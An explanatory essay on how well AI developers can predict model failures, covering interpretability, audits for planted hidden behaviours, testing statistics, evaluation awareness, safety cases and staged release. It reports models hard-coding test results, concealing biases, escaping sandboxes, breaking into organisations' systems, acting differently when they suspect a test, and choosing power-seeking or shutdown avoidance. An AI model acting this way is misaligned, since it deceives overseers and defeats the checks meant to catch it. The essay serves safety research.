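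Developers can prepare for a type of failure without knowing exactly when it will occur. Seismologists can't predict the date of the next earthquake, but they know roughly how often large ones hit a region, so builders can prepare for them. AI developers who expect reward hacking can likewise write tests for it and watch for it in use. But they rarely have even rough estimates of how often it will happen, and without those they can't tell whether a failure is rare enough to accept.

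Knowing how often a failure will occur matters less when one precaution works against every form of it. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had really been cut off from the internet. Developers can remove the connection without predicting when or how a model will misuse it. Flattery is harder to deal with this way, because a chatbot flatters people through the same conversation that makes it useful.

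## What looking inside a model allows one to predict

Developers discovered most of the surprises by watching what their models did. An engineer can predict from drawings how a wing will fail, and mechanistic interpretability might let AI developers make similar predictions if researchers could work out a network's mechanisms from its weights. Much of the research explains behaviour already observed. Such explanations can be useful, but for engineering-style prediction they must also be right about behaviour nobody has observed.

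### A network that adds with angles

The most complete success so far involves a tiny network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers on a dial that runs from 0 to 112 and then returns to 0. On this dial 100 + 50 is 37, because 150 is 37 more than 113. The network trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

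The model soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest, which suggests that it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose quite suddenly to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call such a delayed jump *grokking*.

By studying the weights, Nanda and colleagues found that the network treats each number as an angle. With 113 numbers on the dial, one step is 360 / 113, or about 3.19 degrees:

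100 steps = 318.58°

50 steps = 159.29°

total = 477.88° = one full turn + 117.88°, which is 37 steps

The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine, and combines them using a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

It then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the total. The right answer, 37, is at an angle of zero and scores 1, but on a single dial the wrong answer 38 would score 0.998. The network separates such close answers by using five dials at once, on which a single step covers 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times the basic angle. If the five scores are added with equal weight, 37 gets 5 and 38 gets about −2.

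If this account is right, the network needs those five dials and little else. Nanda and colleagues tested this by deleting parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five greatly increased the loss, but removing everything except the five cut it by 70 percent. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in the middle of the network with short formulas based on the account, which raised the loss by only 3 percent and did not change the accuracy.

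The researchers correctly predicted how the network would behave after alterations nobody had tried. The explanation is less useful for predicting the unaltered network, since anyone can test it on all 12,769 pairs.

It was also of limited help in predicting the sudden jump. The angle mechanism grew steadily between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while the loss on new pairs hardly changed. Someone who could measure that growth would have known an improvement was coming. But the clearest measure tracks the five dials the finished network uses, so the researchers needed the finished network to calculate it. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they could not have predicted when the jump would happen.

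The explanation also doesn't necessarily apply to the next network. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier findings that different training settings can produce different circuits for this task. One simpler kind of network uses about half as many dials as there are numbers, which would be 56 here instead of five. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives a mathematical account of how training produces the dials from random starting weights in two-layer networks. Such a theory could eventually predict a mechanism before training, at least for addition.

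### Features

A language model is much harder to take apart, partly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One likely reason is *superposition*, which means that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern spread over many of them. Two units can represent three concepts this way:

| Concept in the text | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
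| Texas | 1 | 0 |
| Rhyme | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Medicine | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Rhyme and medicine have the same value on unit 1, but the two units together identify any single concept. Problems arise when concepts occur at the same time. Texas and rhyme together give 0.5 and 0.87, the exact opposite of medicine's values. A model can tolerate this if Texas and rhyme rarely appear together.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that researchers train to undo the mixing. It rewrites the model's internal activity as a sum of a few items from a very long list, and its loss penalises using many at once. Researchers call the items *features*, and label each one by reading the passages that activate it. A circuit is a set of features that influence one another.

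*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a related tool that substitutes features for the model's neurons. In a test that left out the easiest tokens, the substitute for a small 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original in half of the cases. When the researchers study a particular prompt, they make up the difference with correction terms that nobody can interpret. They also keep the model's original *attention*, which moves information from one token to another, so their method can show what information moved but not why.

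### From Dallas to Sacramento

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. When asked to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". The researchers found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin", so the model was identifying the state rather than only recalling a memorised phrase. A more direct route from Dallas to Austin was also active.

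If the model reaches its answer by first identifying Texas, replacing Texas with another state should change the answer. The researchers used a prompt about Oakland to find the features for California. They then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones on the Dallas prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento".

The researchers also asked the model for a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it", and features for "rabbit" were active before the model had written any of the second line. The second line ended with "rabbit", and suppressing those features made that ending less likely. Someone reading the features at the line break could therefore have predicted how the second line would end. The researchers found planned words like this in about half of the poems they examined.

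Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that even then it captures only a small part of what the model does. The published examples are successes, so a reader who judged the method by them would overrate it.

A more important limitation for prediction is that researchers construct each diagram by running the model on a prompt, so they already know the answer by the time they can explain it. They can use the diagram to predict what will happen if they interfere with the model, as they did with California. But to predict answers to prompts that nobody has run, they would need to know which connections between features hold across all prompts. Ameisen and colleagues looked for such connections and used them to explain how a model adds small numbers, but in general they found them harder to interpret than the diagrams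 for single prompts.

### Searching for a hidden behaviour

A stricter test is to ask investigators to find a hidden tendency in a model. In a 2025 audit by Sam Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams found a model's hidden aim of exploiting its reward. People can do the same audit only once, because afterwards they know the answer.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent as the investigator, so they could repeat the test with different tools. They trained 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version, for example, favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. The agent, which ran on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and then made ten guesses.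 The audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many fragments of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many messages that the model wrote in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Many replies whose opening words a tool had chosen | 51.6% |
| Adjusting the model's internal state towards honesty | 22.3% |

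The three best tools use only the model's outputs. The second exposed the favouritism towards Anthropic. When the tool made the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model. None of the tools that looked inside the model had helped in this case.

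Looking inside helped in some cases. On the models that were easiest to audit, the five tools that looked inside raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. Sparse autoencoders were of little use overall, but with them the agent found a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 by chat alone. With each of two tools that used only outputs, it found the bias in 15. On the models with the strongest training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with the tools that looked inside than with no extra tool.

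The agent was partly to blame. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder revealed features about the format of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A better investigator might have learned more from the same evidence.

However, planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training a model on one narrow subject changes its internal activity so distinctively that an agent can work out what the training was for. A tendency that developed during months of ordinary training would probably stand out less.

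A successful audit allows one to predict what a model will do in new situations. Someone who learns that a model is biased against AI regulation, for example, can predict how it will respond when a user asks about a bill it has never discussed. An audit that finds nothing is much less informative. Suppose that half of all models have a hidden behaviour, and that an auditor finds it 58 percent of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a clean audit, there would still be a 30 percent chance that the model had a hidden behaviour. For the hardest group of models, where the average success rate across tools was 22 percent, the chance would be 44 percent.

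### Finding an influence without the mechanism

The last row of the table shows that, surprisingly, pushing models towards honesty can hinder an audit. Researchers found a direction in the models' internal state that distinguished honest replies from dishonest ones, and pushed the models towards the honest side. The models then often admitted to misbehaviour they didn't exhibit, and the auditing agent wasted time on false leads.

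The direction clearly influenced what the models said about themselves, but nobody knew how. Knowing that something influences a behaviour isn't enough to predict that behaviour under new conditions. Basu and colleagues got a similar result with Guide Labs' labelled concepts, when switching off the ones for medical hazards corrected some missed hazards.

Researchers have begun trying to predict the effects of adjusting a feature instead of discovering them by trial and error. In preliminary work published in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), a feature's connections to later parts of the model predicted whether adjusting it would change the model's behaviour. This suggests that predicting the effect requires knowing what the feature is connected to as well as its label.

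*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) proposes a way to forecast what else will change when someone adjusts a model. In simplified form,

predicted change in a behaviour = r × W × d

Here d is the adjustment at one layer, W estimates what that adjustment becomes by a later layer, and r measures how strongly the internal state at that later layer indicates the behaviour. The researchers estimate W and r from runs without any adjustment. When they forecast the effects of adjusting a new behaviour, they also leave out everything they have measured about its side effects. This is the right kind of test, because the forecast uses none of the results it is meant to predict. Both estimates are straight-line approximations, so they should work better for small adjustments than for large ones.

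### Foreseeing what training will change

Developers would especially like to know what a round of training will do to a model before they run it. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, trained three models on 50 examples of a single trait, such as cooperation or spitefulness, and measured how 23 other traits changed. They repeated this for each trait and compared several ways of predicting these changes.

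| Basis for the forecast | Correlation with the actual side effects |
|---|---|
| The same training on other models | 0.71 |
| Telling the same model to show the trait, without training | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's judgement | About 0.35 |
| How the traits go together in people | 0.32 |

Some of the side effects would have been hard to guess. For example, training a model to be cooperative also made it more likely to help with harmful requests and to punish people.

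None of these forecasts uses the model's internals. The best of them comes from trying the training on another model and looking at the result, much as engineers use a wind tunnel. Hunter and colleagues also found that the traits fall into three groups that tend to change together and explain about half of the variation in behaviour. In an appendix, they report that these groups are mostly absent from the models' internal activity, so someone looking for the pattern there would probably have missed it.

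Internal measurements have worked better for narrower questions. Li and colleagues used them to rank questions by how bad a model's answers would be after harmful training, and Blank and colleagues used them to predict which favourite animals a model would pick up from lists of numbers. Both predicted results of training, but each group already knew about the effect it was measuring, and nobody had found either effect by looking inside a model.

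### Smaller ambitions

Leading interpretability teams have become less hopeful about complete explanations. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering over the previous year. The team had earlier published negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. It now picks problems that matter for safety and judges a method by whether it helps solve them.

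Neel Nanda had explained the addition network almost completely, so his change of direction carries some weight. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes the team's judgement that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours". These behaviours involve large models that reason at length and work as agents in complicated settings. Henry thinks the tools for reading such models are young, and doesn't conclude that the models are unreadable.

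Nanda opened a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, with work by Anthropic on whether Claude could tell that it was being tested. Anthropic started from something Claude did during a safety test and used the model's internals to investigate that one question. This did not require a full account of how the model operates.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed for interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Detecting a problem is easier than predicting behaviour in general, just as a doctor can detect a disease without knowing how it will progress. Even so, no tool in *AuditBench* came close to detecting problems reliably across all 56 models, although Anthropic's staff have better investigators than Haiku 4.5 and may have better tools.

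Anthropic's interpretability team has since changed its priorities too. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the team used to focus mainly on a long-term programme for "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models". It now gives more attention to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring for misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of past misbehaviour.

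One reason for the change is that newer models reveal less in their written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The team therefore wants to directly read what a model is computing.

Several new tools try to do this. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its own internal activity into ordinary text. The J-lens translates the state of a middle layer into words by measuring how small changes spread through the network, averaged over many positions in a text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the J-lens by sorting the internal states into groups and discarding those that translate poorly. Their version more reliably shows the intermediate ideas in a model's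 reasoning, such as "Texas" in the Dallas example.

A monitor of this kind predicts behavior only over short periods. If it detects that an agent is considering a theft, a developer can stop the agent before it acts, but the monitor doesn't predict, before release, how often the agent will consider one. Lindsey says one of the team's aims is for interpretability to help anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment. This is the least developed of the team's aims, and Hunter and colleagues' results suggest that it will be difficult.

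### Calculating a failure rate from the weights

A few researchers are still pursuing something close to a blueprint. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to use a model's weights, rather than samples of its behaviour, to calculate how often it will fail. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) explains that ARC's researchers try never to assume that unseen behaviour will resemble what they have observed.

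A network with one unit shows why this would be valuable. Suppose its input x is a random number from a standard bell curve, and the network fails whenever x is greater than 5. A tester who tried a million random inputs would have about a 75 percent chance of seeing no failures. Someone who read the threshold from the network and knew the formula for the bell curve could calculate, without running the network, that it fails about once in 3.5 million uses. Butler and Finelli showed that rare failures of this kind are impractical to measure by testing.

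ARC can do a version of this for larger networks with random weights. One of its methods estimates such a network's average output more efficiently than sampling does. However, a network with random weights hasn't learned anything, and it is the learned structure that makes language models useful and possibly dangerous. Winer lists what is still missing, including

- methods for other kinds of network;
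- a way to identify structure as training adds it to the weights;
- a way to handle real inputs, such as the messages people send to ChatGPT, which don't follow a neat formula;
- a mathematical definition of good behaviour.

The last of these is the same missing specification that limits formal verification.

### Evidence that someone had recovered a blueprint

Engineers can use a product's design drawings to predict how it will behave in new conditions and what changing one part will affect, and to rule out some failures. Researchers who claimed to have recovered the equivalent of these drawings for a language model could test that claim by trying to do the same for a model that someone else had trained in the ordinary way. They would study its weights and internal activity, then publish their predictions before anyone checked them.

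Another team would try to predict the same things using only the model's outputs and trials on similar models. This comparison is essential because such methods did best in *AuditBench* and in Hunter and colleagues' experiments. If the team that looked inside did no better, its explanations might still be true, but they would not improve predictions of the model's behavior the way a blueprint improves predictions of a machine's.

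The predictions would need to cover kinds of situation that neither team had tried, and give rates as well as directions. "The model will flatter users more often when they mention their job, in 10 to 15 percent of replies" is specific enough to be proved wrong. The team would also need to predict what changing a particular part of the model would affect and what would stay the same. Nanda and colleagues could do this for the addition network, where removing everything but the five dials did no harm. The behaviours would also need to have arisen in normal training, since planted ones may be easier to find.

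Ruling out failures would be the hardest part. Deep Blue's builders could do it because they knew every way the machine could choose a move. Researchers who find one circuit for a behaviour usually can't say that there isn't another. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, saw Claude reach "Austin" by two routes at once. To show that a model will never do something, researchers would have to account for nearly everything that could affect its output, including the correction terms and the attention that current methods leave unexplained.

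A partial success is more likely, and could still be useful. Researchers might learn to predict one type of behaviour well, such as when a model will make up a reference, without explaining most of the model. Gao and colleagues did this on a very small scale by predicting that a model built to be readable would close long lists wrongly. If developers collected enough predictions like that for ordinary models, their knowledge would be more like a doctor's knowledge of the body than the drawings of an aircraft. They could foresee many problems but not rule out the rest.

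## What behavioural tests can and cannot establish

Developers who cannot read a model's mechanisms rely mostly on behavioural testing to decide whether to release it. They give the model chosen inputs and judge its outputs. This works well for finding common failures. For rare ones, the value of a clean result depends on the number of tests and on whether the model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

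### No failures in 10,000 tries

Suppose a model passes all of n tests, and p is its true chance of failing any one of them. The probability of passing them all is (1 − p)^n. Testers can reject, with 95 percent confidence, any value of p that makes this probability less than 5 percent. The borderline value for large n is

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If a system runs for *n* hours without failing, and its failure rate is constant, engineers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n* per hour. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. By this rule, engineers would need about three billion failure-free hours to show, with that confidence, that a system fails less than once in a billion hours.

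After 10,000 tests without a failure, testers can be fairly confident that the model fails fewer than 3 times in 10,000. Someone who uses it ten times a day would see about one failure a year at worst. But if the model answers a billion requests a day, the same test result is compatible with 300,000 failures a day. To show that it fails less than once a day, testers would need three billion tests without a failure.

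The rule's most important assumption is that the tests are a random sample of what the model will face in use. Suppose one real request in 10,000 gives the model access to somebody's bank account, no test does, and the model makes a serious mistake half the time it has such access. Testers would never see one of these mistakes, however many tests they ran, but the model would make 50,000 of them a day if it handled a billion requests a day.

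### Right once and right every time

The tests also have to be independent of one another. Ten thousand tests made up of 100 questions asked 100 times each may provide little more evidence than 100 tests.

*Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a benchmark by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each made up of an original and three small variations. Every model answered every question six times. The researchers used these answers to estimate how often a model is right on a single try, and how often it would give 16 right answers in a row, four to each question in a family.

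| Model | Right on a single try | Right all 16 times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models averaged about 97 percent on a single try and 85.8 percent on getting all 16 tries at the same question right. If their mistakes had been random, the second figure would have been only about 60 percent. It was higher because their mistakes were concentrated on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on a single try 97.8 percent of the time and on all four tries at the same question 97.5 percent of the time, so the testers learned almost nothing by asking it again.

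Repeatable mistakes help with prediction once someone has found them. Finding them is harder, because a model that failed one question was only slightly more likely to fail near-copies of it. In one set of four similar questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variation. The models answered that variation wrongly in 78 of 108 attempts, but gave only 11 wrong answers across the other three questions. The 18 models come from three companies, so testing a second company's model would have been a poor way to check the first.

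Testers also can't assume that what is easy for people is easy for a model. People did best on the questions about pictures and worst on those about mathematics and following procedures, while the models did the reverse. Visual perception errors made up 73 percent of the models' wrong answers.

While writing the benchmark, Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model got wrong, so their results do not show how often models fail at everyday requests. People got 90.8 percent of the original questions right on a single try, which is worse than the best models, and nobody measured whether a person would be right 16 times in a row.

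### Forecasting the worst request

Engineers learn more from a wing test if they measure how far the wing bends as well as whether it breaks. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to language models. A model picks its words partly at random, so a request that it usually refuses may still get a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. The paper estimates the probability of a harmful answer for each request in a sample and examines the requests with the highest probabilities.

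A bigger sample will usually contain a worse request. Jones and colleagues found that the worst request gets worse in a fairly regular way: the negative logarithm of its probability falls by about the same factor each time the sample grows tenfold. (OpenAI used the same kind of curve to forecast GPT-4's programming scores, with computing power in place of the number of requests.) In this made-up example, it falls by a third each time:

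| Requests in the sample | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative logarithm for the worst request | 9.21 | 6.14 | 4.09 | 2.73 |
| Probability of a harmful answer to it | 0.01% | 0.2% | 1.7% | 6.5% |

A developer who had tested only 1,000 requests would probably have seen no harmful answer, but could still forecast the last two columns from the first two.

To check the method, the researchers had a model write large numbers of requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. Overall, 72 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability, as were 86 percent of those that extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, compared with 72 percent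 for a simpler method.

They also forecast whether some set of instructions from a developer would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. These forecasts were off by about 5 percentage points on average. The error was 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the sample had made the bad choice more likely than the good one. However, the actions were answers to multiple-choice questions, and a model may act differently when it isn't limited to a list of options.

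This improves on the rule of three because it can warn of a failure that no test has produced. But most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate, and only a smaller one counted harmful answers more generally. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of at most a thousand, whereas going from 1,000 tests to a billion requests requires a factor of a million. They also did not study changes in use, and people who want harmful answers change their requests when the old ones stop working. Like a scaling curve, the method covers only behaviours that somebody has thought to measure.

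### Tests that a model can recognise

A language model can behave differently because a situation looks like a test, whereas a wing bends the same way on a test rig as it would under the same load in a storm. An overstrained test section misled the makers of the Comet airliner, but they could have avoided the problem by testing a fresh section. Testing a fresh copy of a language model would not help, because the copy would respond to the appearance of a test in the same way.

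Researchers use the term *evaluation awareness* for a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. The closest parallel in ordinary engineering is probably the software that Volkswagen admitted in 2015 to installing in its diesel cars. It turned the pollution controls fully on when it detected the conditions of an official emissions test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring the cars' exhaust on the road. People wrote that software on purpose, whereas a model may learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it.

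Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of situations of some kind, but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests in ten. In 10,000 tests, it will misbehave about 10 times, and the testers will estimate a rate of 0.1 percent, ten times too low. More tests of the same sort will make this estimate more precise without correcting it. If the model recognises every test, the testers will see no failures, and the upper bound they calculate with the rule of three will be reassuringly low but won't apply to real use.

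A model can also behave worse because it believes it is being tested. The Claude models that broke into real organisations' systems had explained away the evidence that they were not in a simulation. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will behave worse in use than in tests and add a safety margin to allow for the difference.

Models' suspicion that they are being tested is now common enough to be a practical problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 percent of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests. The rate was highest in the situations most relevant to loss of control, including those involving resistance to shutdown and high autonomy. Reading what a model writes does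 not reliably reveal this suspicion. Anthropic described the awareness of a later model, Claude Mythos 5, as "significant, and not always verbalized".

### Less misbehaviour and more suspicion

Claude Mythos 5.2 illustrates how hard such results are to interpret. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced it on November 9. Fable and Mythos use the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos.

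Kovacs's *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 was less likely in controlled tests to escape from its *sandbox*, the closed-off environment in which it was supposed to work. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox, and the model used passwords or files from outside it in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39 percent for Mythos 5.

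Mythos 5.2 also showed more signs of suspecting a test. In a separate audit, an investigator examined each transcript using tools for reading the model's internal state, and a judge scored how strongly awareness of being tested had affected the model's behaviour. A score of 6 or more out of 10 meant that the internal evidence linked the awareness to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored that high in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 for Mythos 5.1 and 32 for Opus 5. These figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

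The missing estimate could matter a lot. Suppose that, in a single test, a model misbehaves in 3 percent of runs and its awareness of being tested affects a choice in 43 percent. If awareness prevented misbehaviour in all of those 43 percent, the rate without it could be as high as 46 percent. If the model misbehaved only when it thought nothing was real, the rate without awareness would be zero. The published results for Mythos 5.2 come from different tests and can't be combined like this, but they also don't establish how often the model would misbehave without awareness.

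One comparison weakly suggests that the improvement is real. Opus 5.5 escaped its sandbox at almost the same rate as Mythos 5.2 but showed noticeably less awareness, so awareness probably doesn't fully explain why both rates are low. Researchers could get better evidence by suppressing the internal signs of awareness and rerunning the tests. They would have to check what else the suppression changed, since pushing models towards honesty in *AuditBench* made them confess to things they hadn't done.

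Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Mythos 5.2 as "low", up from "very low" for earlier models, and attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the break-ins. A handful of real incidents therefore changed the rating despite a large number of tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with "low" but criticises how the company arrives at such ratings: "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe."

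### Safety cases

In aviation and nuclear power, manufacturers give regulators a safety case rather than test results alone. A safety case makes claims about the system's safety in a particular use, presents evidence, and argues that the evidence supports the claims. For an airliner's wing, one claim might be that it will hold 1.5 times the limit load. The evidence is a test in which a wing broke within 3 percent of the predicted load, and the argument is that the calculations cover every load condition and have proved accurate.

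Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, explain why this is hard to do for a language model. A traditional case starts from a fixed design and a list of hazards, and breaks the main claim into smaller ones about the parts. With a language model,

- developers discover abilities and weaknesses after training, so they can't list the hazards beforehand;
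- there is often no agreed right answer to test against, so they compare the model with existing practice, which nobody may ever have certified;
- the organisation that uses the model may rent it from another company, which can change it without notice.

Lee and colleagues keep the three-part structure but allow more kinds of argument, including statistical ones and comparisons with whatever the system replaces. They provide templates for recurring situations, such as a model that changes after approval. The case also stays open while the system is in use, and its owners add test results, newly discovered abilities and monitoring data as they arrive.

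One of their examples is a government system that uses AI to evaluate tenders, the bids that companies submit for public contracts. Part of a case for such a system might look like this:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It cannot award a contract by itself | Only an official's account can sign one | Inspection of the ordinary software around the model |
| Its scores are at least as fair as those of officials | Comparison with current practice | Scores from both for the same past bids, with the companies' names swapped |
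| Instructions hidden in a bid rarely change its score | Testers have tried every trick they know | Results of those attempts, and reports from use |

The claim about awarding contracts supports the kind of prediction engineers are used to, because people designed the software it depends on. The claim about hidden instructions rests on the tricks testers have thought to try, so it has to be reassessed whenever somebody invents a new one. A template makes weak claims easier to spot, but it can't supply missing evidence.

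Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is similarly organised, as eight numbered claims. One is that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Anthropic supports this claim with four kinds of evidence: experience with its earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, the specific training these models received, and its alignment tests.

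Lines of evidence, like backup parts in an aircraft, can fail from a shared cause. Suppose each of four such lines would miss a serious problem 20 percent of the time. If they were independent, all four would miss it only 0.16 percent of the time. But if there were also a 5 percent chance that a model could hide the problem from all of them at once, they would all miss it about 5 percent of the time, roughly 30 times as often. Evaluation awareness could be such a cause, because Anthropic's experience with earlier models presumably comes partly from tests that those models might also have recognised as tests. The report lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

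### Releasing a model in stages

Developers can also gather evidence from real use by releasing a model to a few people first and widening access if nothing goes wrong. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that tests before release can no longer be the main way of keeping models under control. It wants developers and regulators to rely more on staged release, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation.

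The rule of three shows why it helps to release a model in stages. Suppose a company runs 10,000 tests, then sends 1 percent of its billion daily requests to the new model for a day, and then sends it all of them.

| Stage, if no failures occur | Requests so far | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a day this allows at the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 3,000 |
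| 1 percent of requests for a day | 10 million | 3 in 10 million | 300 |
| All requests for a day | 1 billion | 3 in a billion | 3 |

Each stage limits how much can go wrong at the next one. The requests also come from real users, so nobody has to guess what users will ask, and there is no artificial test for the model to recognise.

The table assumes that the company notices every failure. If it notices only one in ten, the true rates are ten times those in the third column. Failures are difficult to notice even when a company looks hard for them. Anthropic at first missed the fourth of Claude's break-ins because the AI agents searching its transcripts had overlooked a set of runs with internet access.

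Early users may also differ from later ones. OpenAI tried its flattering version of GPT-4o on a small number of users, and they liked it. Criminals may not bother with a model until it is widely available. Releasing a model in stages also doesn't help with a failure so bad that it must not happen even once, such as a model giving someone a workable plan for a biological weapon. Developers have to prevent such failures in other ways, for instance by limiting who can use the model or what it can access.

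### When the next model arrives

A service record describes a particular model, which developers soon replace. Recent versions of Claude have differed widely. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Fable 5.1 got all 16 answers right in 49.7 percent of families, and Fable 5.2 did so in 73.7 percent. The rate of sandbox escapes fell from 39 percent in Mythos 5 to 3.1 percent in Mythos 5.2. These are improvements, but predictions about the newer models based on the older models' records would have been badly wrong.

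Even a test done shortly before release may have been run on a slightly different model from the one released. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined an early version of Mythos 5.2 to assess its ability to do AI research. Its published observations date from September 23, almost seven weeks before the release. Its conclusions apply to the released model only if nothing important changed in between.

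People's past requests to a model stay useful for longer than its answers. Jones and colleagues suggest building tests from past use, so a developer could give a new model a random sample of the requests that its predecessor received. Such a sample would resemble real use far better than questions invented by testers, and the model should be less likely to recognise it as a test. This method works less well for agents, because the websites and people that an agent deals with respond to what it does, and a recording can't. Old requests also leave out the new things people start asking for when a model becomes able to do them.

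A new version of a popular model can also build up a track record within days, whereas an airline might need decades to learn as much about an aircraft. Suppose the old model failed seriously 100 times a day in a billion requests, and the company sends 1 percent of requests to the new one. If the new model were no better, it would fail seriously once a day on average. It would have a 37 percent chance of getting through the first day without a serious failure, and a 5 percent chance of getting through the first three.

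Records build up much more slowly for unusual uses. Anthropic's search for break-ins covered about 141,000 runs, and even if it had found none, a true rate of one in 47,000 would still have been plausible. The count restarts with each new model.
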